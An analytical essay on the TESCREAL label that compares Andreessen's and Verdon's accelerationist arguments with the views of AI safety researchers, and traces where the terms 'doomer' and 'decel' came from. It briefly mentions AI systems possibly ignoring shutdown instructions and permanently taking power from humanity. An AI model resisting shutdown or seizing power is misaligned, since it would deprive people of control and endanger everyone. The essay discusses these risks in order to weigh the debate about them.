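# AI accelerationists and AI safety researchers in the TESCREAL bundle: one ideology or two?

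## The TESCREAL label and the two camps it joins

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023. They argue that the seven form a single "bundle" of ideas, and that this bundle drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The bundle, as they define it, can include people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, wants AI development stopped because he expects a system much more capable than people to kill everyone. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wants AI built as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that deaths which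 a delayed AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June 2023 essay in Truthdig, Torres calls Yudkowsky a "TESCREAList" and puts Andreessen "in the TESCREAL neighborhood".

Torres reports that Andreessen had already applied the label to himself, including the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. People sometimes adopt their critics' insults, so the profile is weak evidence of what he believes.

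If accelerationists and safety researchers do belong together under the TESCREAL label, the best-known public argument about AI is within one fairly small school of thought, and both sides think AGI matters most. Otherwise, people who use the label are accusing safety researchers of driving a race that many of them want to stop.

### AGI, existential risk and AI safety

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in 2022 that it aimed to "solve intelligence" by building more general problem-solving systems, which is closer to a test of breadth. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, quotes DeepMind's line as an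 example of how such talk covers machines people dream of building as well as machines that exist. In the abstract of their paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that this vagueness is a safety problem, because engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard principles but cannot properly test an undefined system for safety.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. The second half of that definition is contentious because it depends on what one thinks humanity's prospects are. A world in which people survived for a million years with medieval technology, for example, might or might not count as a catastrophe. Torres reads the term as a disguised reference to utopia, in which an existential risk is anything that would stop us from reaching a posthuman future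 among the stars. But someone who fears AI because it might kill their children needs only the first half of the definition.

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI could cause catastrophe and how to prevent it. Torres credits longtermists with pioneering the field. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gave the field's central worry its most familiar wording when it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement. AI ethics, Gebru's field, is the study of harms that AI causes now, such as discrimination, labour exploitation and environmental damage. Many who work in it think that talk of extinction distracts from those harms.

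### The seven movements

The letters roughly follow the order in which, according to Torres, the movements appeared from the late 1980s on. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond their present biology. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay critical of the label, lists some of the hoped-for improvements: indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical talent to rival John von Neumann's. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, whose members in the late 1980s and early 1990s committed themselves to perpetual progress and self-transformation. Torres concedes that it is mostly defunct but includes it because it influenced the other movements. Singularitarianism is the expectation that technological change will one day become too fast for humans to understand, perhaps because AI systems begin to improve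 themselves, and that this moment, the Singularity, will help bring radical abundance. Modern cosmism, which takes its name from an older Russian school of thought, is the hope that people will merge with their machines, copy their minds into computers and eventually learn to engineer space and time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a former extropian who helped popularise the term "AGI", wrote its manifesto.

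The last four letters stand for three movements that are more concerned with how to think and what to do. Rationalism here means the outlook of a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and not the philosophy of Descartes. Members of this community try to find and correct errors in their own reasoning. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Some of its members have taken highly paid jobs in finance to give the money away. Longtermism, which came out of effective altruism, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

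Longtermists give extinction so much weight because of how many people could live in the future. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, supplied the best-known version of the calculation. If there is a one per cent chance that 10^52 people could one day live as digital minds, the expected number of such lives is 10^50. Reducing the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, then adds 10^30 expected lives. (Bostrom himself put the gain lower, at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, but the conclusion is the same.) By this reasoning, almost any reduction in existential risk does more good than almost any help to people now alive, which is the implication that Torres finds dangerous. The moral claim requires only a very large future population, which need not consist of digital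 minds.

Torres gives two tests in the same essay for how many of these views make someone a TESCREAList. The first is demanding and requires a person to endorse most or all of the bundle. The later one is very easy to pass, since it covers anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Yudkowsky plausibly meets both, since he took part in the early extropian movement and founded the main rationalist website. Andreessen's links are weaker. His manifesto invokes Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity, but an admirer of Kurzweil need not be an effective altruist, and Andreessen clearly isn't one.

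### How the label and the quarrel took shape

Gebru came to the subject as a critic of the AI industry. She co-led a team on ethical AI at Google until December 2020, when, by her account, the company fired her for raising issues of discrimination (Google called it a resignation). She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR. Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, told R.U. Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* about encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s, being very critical of it at first, and publishing a paper against it. Torres later changed position and became a longtermist, and according to the Truthdig essay, spent a decade in the movement before coming to see it as "a destructive and dangerous force".

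The accelerationists had by then organised themselves. In May 2022 four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter that is the earliest known text of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The best known, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. E/acc urged speed on AI, and its name is a play on effective altruism, whose followers had come to urge caution.

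TESCREAL came into public use in early 2023, before Gebru and Torres had published the paper they invented it for. Torres proposed the acronym so that they would not have to keep repeating seven long words. Gebru used it often on social media, and by June the Financial Times, Business Insider, VentureBeat and the Washington Spectator had all used it too. Warnings about AI were in the news that spring. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought a pause was far too little and argued in Time magazine for a halt that governments would impose, by force if necessary. Torres, a hostile reader, summarizes the article as endorsing military strikes on data centres even at the risk of nuclear war.

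Andreessen (2023) entered the argument on 6 June with *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He had helped create Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Shin, 2023), so people in the industry paid attention. Torres's essay for Truthdig, published nine days later, quoted him.

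Andreessen's manifesto followed on 16 October. It lists "existential risk" alongside "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as slogans of what he describes as a long campaign against technology. He thus groups Yudkowsky's chief concern with Gebru's profession, whereas Gebru and Torres group Yudkowsky with Andreessen. The manifesto closes with a list of "patron saints" that begins with the Twitter handles of Beff Jezos and one of his co-authors on the 2022 newsletter.

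The next day, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described debates about AI safety as often splitting between people who want AI development paused or heavily restricted and optimists who oppose limits on innovation. Gebru does not fit well on either side. She believes in neither the apocalypse nor the utopia, and has compared the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists to a secular religion that sells both.

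### The OpenAI board, November 2023

A month later, reporters had an event they could describe as a conflict between the two sides. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of building AGI for the benefit of humanity, not to investors. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no details. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board.

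Much of the press described Altman's removal from OpenAI and his return as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. That account had some basis. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who removed Altman, had ties to effective altruism. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also voted to remove him, and was leading the company's research on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Accelerationists online cheered Altman's return.

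But people close to the events dispute that reading of the board's motives. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days between Altman's dismissal and return, wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached its conclusion. Toner has also described the dismissal as a matter of trust, but she says Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, among other subjects, so on her account safety did play a part.

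Altman is also hard to class as an accelerationist, because he had signed the statement on extinction risk six months before the board dismissed him. Sutskever doesn't fit well as his opponent either, since three days after the vote he signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Some commentators apply the TESCREAL label to both Altman and much of that board. If they are right, the most famous clash between the two camps took place largely within the bundle.

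### Beliefs, origins and the name "ideology"

Gebru and Torres's paper appeared on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Posts and articles had used the term "TESCREAL" for more than a year before the paper made the scholarly case for it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarizes the thesis that the ideals behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

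That is a claim about where ideas came from. Whether accelerationists and safety researchers now believe the same things is a separate question, which one answers by comparing what each camp writes about the future, the danger from AI and what governments should do. Even if the two camps shared both origins and beliefs, that would not show that they hold one ideology. Catholics and Lutherans share an origin and recite the same creed but belong to different churches, and whether one calls theirs a single religion depends on what one is using the word for. A shared origin alone is even weaker evidence. Torres took part in the movement for ten years and so shares a past with Yudkowsky, but nobody would call Torres a TESCREAList today.

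## What accelerationist investors argue

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is about 5,000 words long, mostly in single-sentence paragraphs. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" and called the text a credo for a religion of progress. But the manifesto also makes an argument, and much of it is textbook economics.

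### Growth, markets and 50 billion people

Andreessen begins with economic growth because he thinks everything good depends on it. A society can grow by having more people, by using more natural resources or by improving its technology. He thinks that developed countries are already losing population and that resources have sharp limits, so technology is the only source of growth that can last. A society that stops growing, in his view, turns to fighting over what it already has and eventually collapses. (He also quotes the economist Paul Collier's remark that growth is "not a cure-all", which is hard to square with the idea that everything good comes from it.)

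Andreessen argues that technology needs markets because no central planner can collect everything that buyers and sellers know about their own needs and costs. The economist Friedrich Hayek called this the knowledge problem and argued that prices solve it. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Andreessen adds that through markets, even selfish inventors benefit other people. He cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its value, while the rest goes to everyone else. That figure is an average for past innovations, so it is a poor guide to a technology whose critics fear very large harm to people who never bought it.

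Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land. Better technology lowers prices, lower prices leave people with money to spend on other things, and entrepreneurs develop new technology to sell them those things. Andreessen thinks this cycle can continue forever, and by "accelerationism" he means deliberately speeding it up. The cycle needs intelligence, which AI would supply, and energy, which nuclear fission and later fusion would supply. In his view, more of each helps to produce more of the other, until physical goods are as cheap as pencils.

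Andreessen doesn't expect this to leave people without work, and his reason is comparative advantage. Even someone who is better than you at everything gains by leaving some tasks to you, because their time is worth more on other tasks. The principle is sound, but it implies only that people will have something useful to do, not that they can live on the pay. If a machine can do a translator's work for a dollar a day, an employer has no reason to pay the translator much more than that. Andreessen answers that technology raises wages by making workers more productive. That has been true on the whole for two centuries, as machines took over some tasks and people moved to others, but it might not hold for a machine that can do nearly all of them.

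Abundance would also allow many more people to live. Andreessen agrees with the economist Julian Simon that people are "the ultimate resource", since more people have more ideas. He thinks the population could "quite easily" reach 50 billion, about six times what it is now, and go far beyond that once we settle other planets. Jones (2023), reporting on the manifesto for Fortune, noted that he assumes this settlement will happen.

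Andreessen writes that the manifesto's enemies are ideas, not bad people. Besides "existential risk", they include central planning, "de-growth" and the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. He blames that principle for the failure to build more nuclear power stations, which he calls perhaps the West's most catastrophic mistake in his lifetime. This is his best historical example, because coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. But most of humanity would survive even the worst reactor accident and could learn from it, while people who worry about AI fear an accident that would leave too few survivors for that.

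Andreessen gives a list of 56 "patron saints" in place of endnotes. About a third of them are economists. The list includes John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet whose Futurist manifesto Andreessen paraphrases. It also includes Kurzweil, but none of the founders of effective altruism or longtermism. Farrell remarks that Hayek might seem a surprising choice, since he fiercely criticized what he called the "religion of the engineers".

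### Whether Andreessen is a utopian

Torres thinks a dream of utopia through technology unites the TESCREAL bundle, but Andreessen says he is not a utopian. Under the heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", he sides with what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which means taking people as they are, testing ideas in practice and letting people choose for themselves. He contrasts this with the unconstrained vision of people who think experts can redesign society, and he lists Thomas More's *Utopia* among his enemies.

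In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, the journalist David Meyer (2023) was not persuaded by Andreessen's denial that the manifesto is utopian. Andreessen's earlier writing supports Meyer. In an essay from four months before the manifesto, Andreessen wrote of a "near utopia", and in another line, quoted by Shin, he looks forward to a "material utopia".

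These statements are compatible with the disclaimer because Sowell's distinction is about how to improve society, not how good it could become. Someone who distrusts every planner can still expect prices near zero and cities on other planets. The disclaimer therefore distinguishes Andreessen from central planners, but he still hopes for near-limitless abundance, which is most of what his critics mean when they call him a utopian.

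Andreessen fits the description badly in two other ways. First, he isn't confident that the good future will arrive. The policy writer James Pethokoukis, in *How social media is saving the AI revolution*, recalls asking him in November 2023 why he thought the next 50 years would not be as disappointing as the last 50. Andreessen replied that they probably would be. Second, he doesn't justify present sacrifices by the number of people who might live later. He treats his 50 billion people as a benefit of growth and a source of further ideas. Unlike Bostrom, he never multiplies their number by a probability to show that they outweigh the living. When he accuses people of causing deaths, he means the deaths of people who could die soon.

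### Delay as "a form of murder"

The accusation of murder takes up only two sentences of the manifesto. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. AI will save people who would otherwise die.
2. Slowing AI down stops it from saving some of them.
3. Stopping someone from being saved is killing them, in the way that a murderer kills.

It follows that slowing AI down is a form of murder.

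AI will very plausibly save some people. Andreessen mentions car crashes, pandemics and soldiers killed by their own side, and one can think that software could prevent some of those deaths without believing in a utopia. But AI could also cause deaths, for instance by helping someone make a weapon, so to answer a cautious opponent, Andreessen has to argue that AI will save more people than it kills. The manifesto contains no estimate of this net effect.

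Only some ways of slowing AI down would prevent it from saving lives. Andreessen writes of "any deceleration", but a government could limit the training of the largest general-purpose models without restricting a program that reads mammograms. Going slower now can also make progress faster in the long run. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, for example, helped turn the public against nuclear power, and an industry with fewer accidents might have built more reactors. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) applies the same idea to AI and summarizes it as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The slogan could be wrong, but anyone who wants the benefits of AI as soon as possible has to consider it.

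The premise that preventing a rescue amounts to killing is the weakest. Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them. If I walk past a stranger drowning in a canal, I do something terrible, but I don't murder her, as I would if I had pushed her in. Preventing a rescue is somewhere in between. A man who slashes an ambulance's tyres so that the patient inside dies has done something very close to killing. Andreessen needs the people who would slow AI down to resemble that man, but they mostly don't, because the ambulance was already on its way, the patient had a claim to it, and the man had no decent reason to stop it. A better comparison is a regulator who holds back a new drug until trials have shown that it is safe. Some patients die waiting, but even if the drug turns out to work, we don't call the regulator a murderer, because she was trying to protect those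 same patients from a drug that might have poisoned them.

The premise would also make too many people murderers. A company that hires a biologist away from malaria research to work on advertising prevents rescues, and so does an investor who outbids a hospital for a building. If they are murderers, calling someone a murderer no longer means that they did something especially bad. The premise can also be used against Andreessen. If people commit murder whenever they unintentionally contribute to deaths that would not otherwise have happened, then anyone who speeds up AI and thereby raises the chance of a catastrophe even slightly risks being a murderer too.

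The point is serious even without the word "murder". Delaying AI leads to deaths, and people who propose a delay should count them. Whether a delay is justified despite those deaths depends on how likely AI is to kill us, and Andreessen had argued four months earlier that we can dismiss that possibility.

### Why Andreessen thinks AI will not kill us

Marc Andreessen made that argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on a16z's site. Shin reports that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. His chief reason is that AI is not alive. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution made them that way, whereas AI is math and code that people build, own and control. He writes that it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

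Andreessen's point that AI isn't alive misses what most safety researchers fear. They fear that engineers will train very capable systems to pursue a badly specified objective, and that the systems will pursue it by means that hurt people. A system could do this without being alive or wanting anything in the way that people do, just as a chess program with no evolved urge to win will still take an undefended queen. Andreessen can't settle the matter by describing AI as something people control, because whether people could still stop such a system is what is in dispute. Later in the essay he predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", which makes the question more pressing. A serious fault in that layer could be disastrous even if the layer isn't alive.

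Andreessen also objects that the fear is unscientific. He asks what would falsify it and how we would know that we were getting into danger. This is a good challenge to anyone who predicts doom without saying what would change their mind, though Andreessen doesn't say what would falsify his own prediction that AI will save the world. Safety researchers can partly meet the challenge by testing, in a controlled setting, whether a system ignores an instruction to shut down. They can't test extinction itself, but nobody has tested whether an all-out nuclear war would end civilisation either, and we don't take that as a reason to stop worrying about it.

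The rest of his case concerns motives. He borrows a distinction from the economics of regulation between "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", named after two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States. Baptists sincerely thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers sold it illegally at a profit. He casts sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists, and people who would benefit from regulation as the Bootleggers, including researchers whose salaries depend on AI being seen as dangerous. He also suggests that some AI developers exaggerate the risk because it makes their work sound important. He compares the whole movement to cults that await the end of the world.

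Andreessen admits that attacking people's motives is not enough and that he must also consider their arguments. In discussing motives, he writes that after the 2008 financial crisis, reformers promised to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the resulting law left those banks bigger than before. AI regulation might likewise protect the largest companies from competition. That possibility is a reason to write the rules carefully even if AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

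An investor can share Andreessen's hopes without sharing his lack of fear. A week after his essay appeared, a fellow venture investor responded in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. The investor agreed "100%" with Andreessen's list of benefits and was eager to fund companies that would deliver them, but disagreed with what came next in the essay.

### Verdon's argument from physics

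Verdon reached a similar conclusion about speed through a much stranger argument. He announced e/acc on Twitter as Beff Jezos, and other users reacted with a mix of enthusiasm and confusion, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive the movement's principles from physics.

They start from a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England called dissipative adaptation. It rests on a result about heat. When a group of molecules changes from one arrangement to another and gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T, the change and its exact reverse differ in probability by the ratio

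P(change) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where k is a constant of nature. The more heat a change gives off, the harder it is to undo, which is why a burnt match never reassembles itself. England's idea is that an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, keeps shaking matter into new arrangements. Changes that absorb a lot of that energy and give it off as heat are the least likely to reverse. Over time the matter may therefore settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy from that source, and England thinks this might help to explain how life began.

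Verdon and bayeslord claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). They describe life as matter that has become good at this, and companies and states as larger organisms made of many intelligent ones. They say that intelligence helps living things find more energy, and that capitalism directs resources to whichever of these larger organisms are most useful to civilisation. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics behind e/acc, describes the claim as a principle that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life, including lifelike systems such as countries and markets.

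The equation does not support a claim this strong. It compares a change with its own reversal, whereas Verdon and bayeslord are comparing one future with another. Their comparison also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each future, and a state that would give off enormous heat may be practically out of reach. England's own comparison of different outcomes has a separate term for this. Thermodynamics also gives little information about speed. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressures, but it turns into graphite too slowly to notice. Verdon and bayeslord's extension of the argument to markets is an analogy, because they offer no equation that connects molecules to companies.

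Their case against regulation comes from biology. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that, under certain assumptions, the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that civilisation should keep variety high by letting people experiment with new technology, and that regulators slow progress by suppressing that variety. They add that no government could steer a system as complex as an economy, even with complete information about it. But natural selection improves a population only if some members survive when the less fit die. If one experiment could destroy the whole population, more variety would mean more chances of that happening. The biological argument therefore works only for experiments that civilisation would survive, and safety researchers think some AI experiments are not among them.

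Verdon measures progress by the Kardashev scale, on which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. In the usual modern version, a Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, Type II all the energy of its star and Type III all the energy of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan added a formula for values between the types, K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so K is about 0.73, and each whole step up the scale means using ten billion times as much power. Followers of e/acc see climbing this scale as a duty because, according to Verdon and bayeslord's notes, life and intelligence can last only by finding new energy, most of which is outside the solar system.

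### From what the universe does to what people ought to do

Even if the physics were right, it would show only what tends to happen, and Verdon wants to tell us what to do. He and bayeslord bridge this gap by saying that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". The universe has no will in the ordinary sense, and if it had one, we would need a reason to obey it. A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. Although the doctor has the chemistry right, he has given no reason to let her die.

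Another difficulty is that if the universe is bound to produce ever greater civilisations, accelerationists don't need to promote them on Twitter. If we could choose a slower path, we need a reason other than physics to go fast.

Turning free energy into entropy can't be good in itself. If it were, forest fires would be good, and the Sun would do far more good than humanity could for a very long time. Verdon and bayeslord seem to sense the problem, because their wording changes. They say the universe favours matter that converts free energy into entropy, but that e/acc should aim for a civilisation that converts free energy into "utility". That change of word introduces the moral claim that growing intelligence and civilisation is good. Many people would accept this claim without any argument from thermodynamics.

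A stronger, more modest version of the argument would be that people who want intelligent life to survive should favour growth, because static civilisations eventually lose to growing ones or run out of energy. This version rightly starts from something people want, but its conclusion depends on whose survival they want. Someone who wants humanity to survive will take little comfort in the survival of some kind of intelligence, and Verdon and bayeslord say that they have no particular loyalty to biological life.

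### What follows from one case and not the other

Andreessen lists Verdon first among his patron saints, and both men distrust central control for broadly Hayekian reasons. Andreessen's energy goals would also take humanity far up the Kardashev scale that Verdon uses. He wants everyone to consume as much energy as Americans do now, and then 1,000 times that much. An American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts, so eight billion people would need about 7 × 10^16 watts, or two-fifths of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. That is past Type I on Sagan's formula. Fifty billion people would need about two and a half times all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and since nearly all of the energy would end up as heat, they could not all live that way on this planet.

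But their arguments differ, and one can accept either without the other. Andreessen's case rests on human welfare, so it would fail if AI made most people poorer or killed a great many of them. Under Verdon's thermodynamic argument, a disaster that killed most people would not count against e/acc if the survivors, or whatever came after them, went on to use more energy. The murder argument would be hard even to state in those terms, because thermodynamics gives no reason to care about any one death.

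Unlike Verdon's theory, economics also leaves room for regulation. Prices reflect the costs that buyers and sellers bear, but not the harm to a village downwind of a factory, which is why most economists, including many who love markets, accept some limits on pollution. A risk of catastrophe from AI would be a harm of the same kind, since it would fall on billions of people who had no part in the sale. An economist who believed in that risk could share all of Andreessen's enthusiasm for markets and still want limits on AI. Andreessen's position therefore depends on denying the risk, but his claim that the danger is a category error is the one he defends least well.

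Andreessen argues that AI is safe because it is a tool with no goals, like a toaster. Verdon can't defend him on those grounds, because Verdon and bayeslord expect higher forms of intelligence to out-compete lower ones. They liken people who resist this to a species afraid of its own descendants. The toaster comparison fails if they are right about where AI is going. But if AI is just a tool, e/acc has to wait for some other technology to bring about the next stage of evolution.

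Andreessen and Verdon would also disagree about when to stop. If people became very rich, had everything they wanted and decided to stay on Earth, Verdon would see that as a failure. Andreessen thinks this won't happen because wants are endless, but nothing in his economics implies that it would be wrong.

### Restatements since 2023

In October 2023 Andreessen called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". That description was difficult to maintain by July 2024, when *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) named bad government policy as the greatest threat to technology start-ups and described American technological supremacy as a first-class political issue. The argument was now directed at officials who might act on mistaken ideas, rather than at the ideas themselves.

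In early 2026 their firm reissued older material. On 1 January it re-posted the conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answer questions about the manifesto. According to a podcast listing, on 5 January it reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), an interview about the June essay. The interview is still described as explaining why fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. These reissues are weaker evidence of Andreessen's views than a new statement would be, because the firm may have re-posted the material without reconsidering it.

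Andreessen's new statements that spring were mostly about work. In April he dismissed stories about job losses from AI as "all fake" and forecast a boom in jobs. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that future programmers would oversee thousands of bots, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. He said a bot doesn't resent being asked to redo a design, never gets sick and never files a complaint with HR. He thinks such bots will give each worker a "universal basic superpower", and he said programmers who use AI now work longer hours than before. These claims fit his theory that machines make people more productive, but his design example fits it less well because the bot does a graphic designer's whole job.

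His firm, a16z, was making the economic case at greater length. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a16z had answered research on the decline of entry-level jobs by pointing out that the same researchers also found increases where AI assists workers. The article contrasts this with economist Anton Korinek's view that if the quest for AGI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". The evidence a16z cites can't refute him, because it comes from systems that still leave much of the work to people.

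According to *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a profile on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, Andreessen stumbled for about half a minute when Rogan asked him to make the case for AI to the audience. He then called AI a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, almost the same image he had used in the manifesto.

Later accounts of Verdon's case describe more down-to-earth aims. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with him, says that Verdon started e/acc as a cultural counterforce to movements that spread distrust of technology, and that it aims for a cultural and then a technological renaissance in the West. Someone could work toward that renaissance without having any opinion about entropy.

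## Whom the words "doomer" and "decel" describe

Accelerationists call people who they think spread distrust of technology "doomers" and "decels". They apply these words to anyone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, wants AI slowed down or dislikes technology in general, as if these attitudes always went together. People often hold one without the others, and few of the best-known targets fit all three descriptions.

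### Where the words came from

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about peak oil, the point after which the world's oil production would decline for good, used it for those who expected industrial civilisation to collapse, and some of those pessimists adopted it themselves. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the Doomer into a cartoon character, a young man in a black hat who smokes, sleeps badly and has given up on the future. By the time people applied the word to AI, it could refer to a forecast of disaster or to a feeling of hopelessness. Someone who works to prevent a disaster may share the forecast but hasn't given up.

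Yudkowsky became an obvious target for the word "doomer" in April 2022, when he wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive AGI and should try to die with dignity. Fudzilla's *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023) quotes Andreessen's complaint, in a June 2023 essay, of a "wall of fear-mongering and doomerism". Fortune (2023) used "doomers" in a headline about him the day after the essay appeared.

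"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is newer, and accelerationists popularised it. In a December 2023 Truthdig essay, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres guessed that it is also a play on "incel", the name for an online subculture of resentful single men. At first the word wasn't specific to AI. The New Atlantis described a decel as anyone with a passive, overly cautious approach to the future. In the technology industry, the typical decel worked at a large company and chased promotions instead of building something new. Verdon's slogan was "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". Degrowth is the proposal that rich countries should shrink their economies to protect the environment, which is a strange position to attribute to Yudkowsky. Andreessen's manifesto also links the two, naming "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" together as an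 enemy.

The founders of e/acc have sometimes been more careful. Verdon's co-author bayeslord wrote that he didn't want to see another tweet claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He called such work valuable "reliability engineering" and said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". By that standard, a safety researcher is an opponent only if she spreads fear or seeks power. But her critics can't observe her motives directly, and they have tended to infer them from her opinions about AI.

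### Expecting catastrophe, wanting delay and disliking technology

A person can expect AI to end humanity without wanting to slow it down. The philosopher Nick Land, a hero to many accelerationists and the source of Andreessen's phrase "techno-capital machine", wrote of the human species disintegrating once AI is good enough. Clarke's spring 2026 essay, *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, is a milder case. Clarke expects AI to cause hundreds of thousands of deaths even if everything else goes well, and thinks accelerationists seem unhinged because they won't admit it, but would still side with them over the doomers "every time".

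People can also think a catastrophe worth preventing without expecting it to happen. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps, from people being able to build such systems to the takeover being a catastrophe, and arrived at about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. An engineer might similarly close a bridge that has a one-in-twenty chance of collapsing without expecting it to collapse. A commenter on Zvi's newsletter, which is widely read by people who worry about AI, remarked that many safety researchers don't put the probability of doom especially high.

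Other people want AI slowed for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as jobs or data centres' water use. One of Clarke's readers imagined a doomer telling a left-wing critic of AI that the water isn't a problem but that AI might destroy humanity, and the critic having no idea what the doomer means. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, from autumn 2026, Zvi quoted a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. He doubted that opinion had really moved that far, and another pollster found that AI ranked only 22nd among 39 issues by importance to voters. Still, most Americans are decels if the word just means someone who wants AI slowed.

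The accusation of hostility to technology is the least accurate of the three. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming service Twitch and later ran OpenAI for a few days, said in 2023 that the chance of an AI catastrophe was between 5 and 50 per cent. He wrote that if AI development was then moving at a speed of ten, he would aim for one or two rather than a complete halt. He fits the first two descriptions fairly well, but he also says he favours acceleration in nearly everything except AGI. Rob Bensinger, who has long worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says much the same of himself.

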